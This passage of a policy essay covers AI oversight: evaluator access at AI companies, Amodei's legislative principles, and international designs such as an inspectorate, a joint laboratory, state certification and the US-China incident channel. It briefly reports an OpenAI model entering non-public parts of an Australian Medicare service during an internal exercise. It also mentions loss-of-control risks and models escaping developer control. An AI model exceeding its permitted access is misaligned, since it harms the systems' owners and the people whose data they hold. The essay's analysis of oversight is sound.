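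The two accounts could describe the same conversations. An employee may think he is fully answering an investigator's question, while his manager thinks he is giving away a secret. OpenAI has good reasons to control some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting a secret or protecting itself from scrutiny without knowing what Korbak told METR.

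Even on OpenAI's account, though, the company under investigation decided what its staff could tell the investigator and judged whether they had exceeded those limits. The dismissals did not suppress METR's report, which was already public, but they could make employees more guarded and the next report less informative.

Nuclear workers have better protection than AI company employees. Federal rules forbid a plant's owner to punish an employee for taking a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the commission can fine an owner who does. AI companies could copy part of this in their contracts with evaluators. A contract could list the subjects that are off limits, let staff answer questions on everything else, and have someone outside the management chain decide disputed cases. It would also protect the company's secrets, because employees would know what they could not discuss.

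### Amodei's five principles

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and in November he outlined legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in more detail.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

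Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". This would help with the problem at OpenAI, because evaluators who can read internal documents depend less on which employees dare to talk. Anton Leicht's blog post *send them in* argues for going further. He wants overseers permanently inside the company, reading its internal messages and questioning executives, because dangerous decisions can come long before a model is ready for release. The risk, as with the Frontex officer on a Greek island, is that an overseer who spends years among the people she watches starts to see things their way.

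The other two principles concern speed. One would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to develop its successors. The other would moderate the pace of progress across the whole industry. Companies would find this difficult to arrange privately, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break competition law. Douek used the word "cartel" for platforms that removed the same videos, and the word would apply more literally to such an agreement. A statute would avoid the legal problem and would also bind companies that refused to join.

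That is also Amodei's main argument against relying on voluntary measures. He writes that a single unsafe company could endanger the public, even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved safely. He reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving later ones, and that it has delayed its next training run from November to January. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These steps place some burden on the company, but it can drop them whenever it likes.

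### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Amodei (2026) had already mentioned the accusation in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

One version of the charge is that the rules would be too strict for everyone else. Testing and embedded evaluators cost large and small companies roughly the same, so they burden newcomers more. A limit on speed could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

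Critics also say the rules would be too lenient on Anthropic itself, and their best evidence is the draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) judged this much weaker than a rival proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the backlash (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

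The November essay has no such threshold. A power to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk, including one never released outside the company, would most restrict the company with the strongest models. If that company is Anthropic, its plan would restrict it before its rivals, which counts against the idea that the plan is only a way to hold them back. However, an essay commits the company to less than a bill does. Better evidence will be the wording Anthropic supports once Congress starts to define "unacceptable" and decides who licenses the evaluators and who pays them.

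Congress may get that far soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen how their inaction hurt them in the midterm elections.

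## International AI oversight bodies, running and proposed

An American statute would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not a lab in Beijing, and a model trained in one country can cause harm in others. By late 2026 governments had created several international bodies to deal with AI risks, but none can order a company or a state to do anything. Most proposals for stronger bodies copy older institutions, such as nuclear inspectorates and aviation auditors, and share some of their weaknesses.

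### The network of government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that study and test AI models. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China.

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of AI. After a meeting in San Diego, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced a new name that dropped "safety" and included "measurement", and Britain became the coordinator. The change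 annoyed some people who wanted more from the network, but "measurement" is a fair description of what it does.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's latest results. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished the first guidance document, 20 months after the network's launch. It advises outside evaluators on topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and capability elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. If evaluators do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

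The network cannot require a company to hand over a model or a government to act on test results. Any such power has to come from a member's own law. The strongest example is the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models and fine the makers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Elsewhere, institutes mostly depend on companies' permission to test models.

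### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but they may not prescribe policy. At the Dialogue, governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue deals with military AI.

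The panel resembles the UN's climate panel, but unlike climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission, AI scientists need a company's consent to examine a model that exists only on its servers. The panel cannot require companies to give that consent, so it can say little about unreleased models beyond what their developers choose to reveal.

The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the panel because no state has a veto in the Assembly, but it has no obligation to act on the panel's reports.

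### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration, mainly because of how they were staffed.

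In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try again, announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government could report incidents to the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

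In November the US-China alert channel for superintelligence incidents was still under development. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave no start date. By 17 November the public did not know who would staff the channel or what a government should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

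The same article describes a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, a quick call from Washington might have kept Beijing from treating the intrusion as an American attack. But OpenAI would first have had to tell Washington, and an official there would have had to decide that the matter was serious enough to call Beijing. The public statements on the channel do not require either step.

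Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention the incident channel. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no military agreement, so the two sides differ in how they describe what they agreed.

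The channel could still be useful. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, and that both sides want to be able to manage a crisis. A phone line is cheap and requires little trust between the two governments. But it does not make either government accountable for its models, because no published rule requires them to use it.

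### An inspectorate for AI

OpenAI's leaders proposed "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority would inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, but leave smaller ones alone. It could also restrict how companies deploy the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to respond quickly as AI changes.

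In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would have to let each side check that the other had slowed down.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might check the training of large AI models. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which an inspectorate could count much as nuclear inspectors count fuel. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model during training, and the company would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then pick some chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the company's record, and repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. They would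 also need to track chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a secret supply.

Inspectors can use this method to catch a company that lies about how it trained a model, but not to determine whether the model is dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount needed for a first bomb. Its inspectors can weigh plutonium, but AI inspectors have no similar quantity to measure that separates safe models from dangerous ones.

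Oversight proposals usually use computing power as a proxy for danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. The draft would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 top-end chips. Thresholds this low would cover almost every dangerous model, along with a great deal of harmless work. Governments would be easier to persuade to accept a higher threshold, but it would miss more dangerous models as developers learn to train them with fewer chips.

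OpenAI's proposal was only a short blog post. It left out who would vote on the authority's decisions and who would compensate people harmed by a model that had passed inspection.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. Several proposals would create a similar shared laboratory for AI, although its purpose differs from one proposal to another.

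*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes the most ambitious body. Only its multinational laboratory would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and governments would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. This would end the race between companies, but it would also give extraordinary power to the governments that controlled the laboratory, and they would still need inspectors to enforce the ban.

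*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes a more modest version, a laboratory that would do only safety research. It would give researchers the computing power and access to models that universities lack. The paper notes that companies may not want to share their models, and that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose products most need their work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that he wanted a CERN for advanced AI, together with an inspectorate and a supervising body of many countries.

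CERN is a poor model for an international laboratory that would build the world's most powerful AI. CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. The AI laboratory would have to keep its models secret, and its members' armed forces would certainly be interested in its work.

CERN also gives each member state one vote, which the United States would be unlikely to accept in a laboratory built mostly on American technology. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, and the United States began with 61 percent of the votes. Major decisions needed a vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's share, so the Americans could block anything but needed some support from others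 to act. EuroHPC's members use a similar system to vote on buying a computer.

A joint laboratory would own the computers, employ the staff and build the models, so it would be easier to tell who had done what than in a police network. But its members would also oversee it, so its governing council would both promote and regulate its work, as the former US offshore drilling regulator did with that industry. A government that had spent billions on a model would find it hard to vote against using it.

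### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would check governments instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for national AI regulation, then check whether each state's rules met them and whether the state enforced those rules. The paper's contributors include academics and two Microsoft employees, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell.

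If a state failed certification, certified states would refuse to import its products that contained or depended on AI, and would stop selling it specialised chips and other things it needed to build AI. Each state would apply these measures under its own law, so the organisation would not need an army or the Security Council.

Aviation is one of the precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately rates foreign aviation regulators. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's regulator in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in 2023. The airlines had a strong reason to press their government for better regulation, as Trager and colleagues hope AI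 companies would.

The approach helps accountability by keeping the main overseer inside one country, where parliament can summon the regulator's head and courts can overturn its decisions. But the paper is mainly about getting states to regulate, and it leaves them to decide who pays if a model they approved causes harm. A victim's chances of compensation could depend heavily on which country approved the model.

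### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved fastest from proposal to organisation. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

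Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, mostly poorer countries with little say over AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told a conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). WAICO's objectives include wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and safe and ethical AI (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)).

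Xinhua's two reports describe no inspections, penalties or complaints procedure. Their absence would be a serious fault in an inspectorate, but a country without its own AI industry may care more about getting access to models than inspecting them. Liability is a harder question. If WAICO helps a member adopt a Chinese model that then leaks its citizens' medical records, it is unclear from the reports whether WAICO, the Chinese company or the member's own government would be responsible.

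The four designs give different answers to the questions about control, but none settles who pays:

| | Inspectorate | Joint laboratory | Certification | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Inspectors judge models; member states probably vote on breaches | A council of member states | National regulators judge models; the organisation judges states | Member states, in some form |
| Who must explain? | The inspectorate, to its members | The laboratory, to the states that fund it | The regulator, to its parliament and courts | No procedure in Xinhua's accounts |
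| Who can compel a correction? | The authority on paper; in practice, the state where the company is | The council, inside the laboratory | The national regulator, under threat of trade limits | Nobody, in Xinhua's accounts |
| Who pays for harm? | Open | Open | Left to national law | Open |

### A missed capability under two designs

Suppose a Finnish company trains a model in Finland on a supercomputer that belongs to nine governments. Claire, a Canadian inspector, tests whether the model can break into hospital software. She does not give it tools for running its own code, and it fails to break in. The company releases the model. Criminals later connect it to such tools and shut down a Brazilian hospital's records system for a week, and several patients are badly hurt.

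Under an inspectorate, Claire works for the international agency, so Canada cannot question her as it could one of its own officials. She explains her mistake to the agency's director, who explains it to a board of governments. Finland and some of the computer's other owners may sit on that board, while Brazil may not. The agency can withdraw its approval, but it relies on Finland to make the company act. If the company has already published the model for anyone to download, neither the agency nor Finland can do much.

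The hospital then looks for someone to sue. The agency would probably have immunity, as the nuclear and chemical inspectorates do. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. In 2016 an American appeals court dismissed a claim by victims because the UN was immune. Suing the agency's members might not help either. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued its member governments, but Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that those governments did not owe the council's debts.

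The supercomputer's owners can say that nobody asked them to check what customers were training. That leaves the company, but it can point out that it passed the inspection, and it may not have enough money to compensate the hospital anyway. The hospital may therefore recover nothing, even though several parties contributed to the harm.

Under certification, Finland's regulator tests and approves the model. Claire belongs to the international team that audits the regulator. She reads this model's file as a sample and does not notice that the regulator tested the model without tools. Her mistake matters more here because the regulator may have tested every other Finnish model the same way, and other certified countries accept those models based on Finland's certificate.

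Something similar happened in aviation, where regulators around the world largely relied on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes partly to software that the American regulator had not properly understood.

Explanations would be better than under the inspectorate because Finland's parliament could summon the head of the regulator and Finnish journalists could request the file. The regulator could also order the company to withdraw the model without waiting for an international vote. If the regulator refused, the organisation could cancel Finland's certificate, but that would hurt every Finnish company that sells AI abroad. Washington's subway overseer has a similar problem because it can close a line but has few smaller penalties that work.

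Whether the regulator would pay depends on Finnish law, but the nine owners would again owe nothing. In the United States, the regulator probably would not pay, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that victims could not sue the federal aviation regulator for carelessly certifying a plane.

Space law deals with shared ownership better. Under a 1972 treaty, states that launch a satellite together are jointly and severally liable if the satellite causes damage on the ground, and the victim's government does not have to prove carelessness. A state counts as a launching state even if it only provided the territory or the launch site. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada asked for.

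If a similar rule covered AI, Brazil could claim the hospital's full losses from any of the nine owners, so all of them would want to know what people were training on their shared computer. The rule would need limits, because a computer's owner has less control over a criminal's use of a model than a state has over its own satellite. Governments would also stop sharing computers if the financial risk were too large. A cap on liability and a common fund, like the one American nuclear operators have, could make that risk bearable.

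### Speed and secrecy

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957. Governments agreed on much stronger inspection powers only in 1997, after inspectors had failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. If an AI inspectorate also took four years to open, its first rules would probably have been written for models no longer in use.

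OpenAI suggested in 2023 that companies could start following an agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then enforce them before the agency existed. Trager and colleagues rely on national regulators, who can change a testing rule without renegotiating a treaty. Their approach is stronger, but the organisation would also have to update its own standard quickly while many governments argued over the wording. The institute network took 20 months to produce non-binding guidance.

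Companies also fear that an inspector might steal a model or pass on its secrets, and governments fear that a detailed report could teach someone how to misuse it. Shavit's method addresses part of this, because inspectors can compare fingerprints without copying the whole model. Certification keeps most secrets in the country where the company already operates. Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should publish an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, according to AISI.

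That is a sensible line for the public, but the lawyers for the hospital in Brazil would need to know which tests Claire ran and what she left out. An oversight body could let a court see this material in private. None of the designs provides for this, and it would be much easier to agree on before an accident.

### Sovereignty and vetoes

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later his government agreed to the channel with China. The two positions are consistent, since a phone line takes no authority from either country, but they suggest that this administration is unlikely to accept an inspectorate that could stop an American training run.

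Supporters of certification reply that no foreign official would give orders to an American company. This is true, but small countries would have less choice. The Financial Action Task Force, another of the models in Trager and colleagues' paper, has about 40 members but sets anti-money-laundering standards for some 200 jurisdictions. A country on its list of weak performers finds it harder to deal with foreign banks, even if it had no vote on the standards. An AI organisation run the same way would decide whether a small country such as Togo could buy chips, and that country may well prefer WAICO.

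The Security Council veto is a problem mainly for an inspectorate that sends its worst cases to the Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it covered in 2025, and China 15 percent. So the two countries where a serious violation is most likely could each veto the response to it.

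The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would build its treaty around those two countries from the start, on the theory that each would accept limits if it could verify the other's. Trager and colleagues avoid the Security Council by having every certified state apply the trade measures itself, so there would be no single vote to block. That might work well against a country like Finland, but acting against the United States would require the other members to give up American models and most of the world's best AI chips, which would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the Americans.
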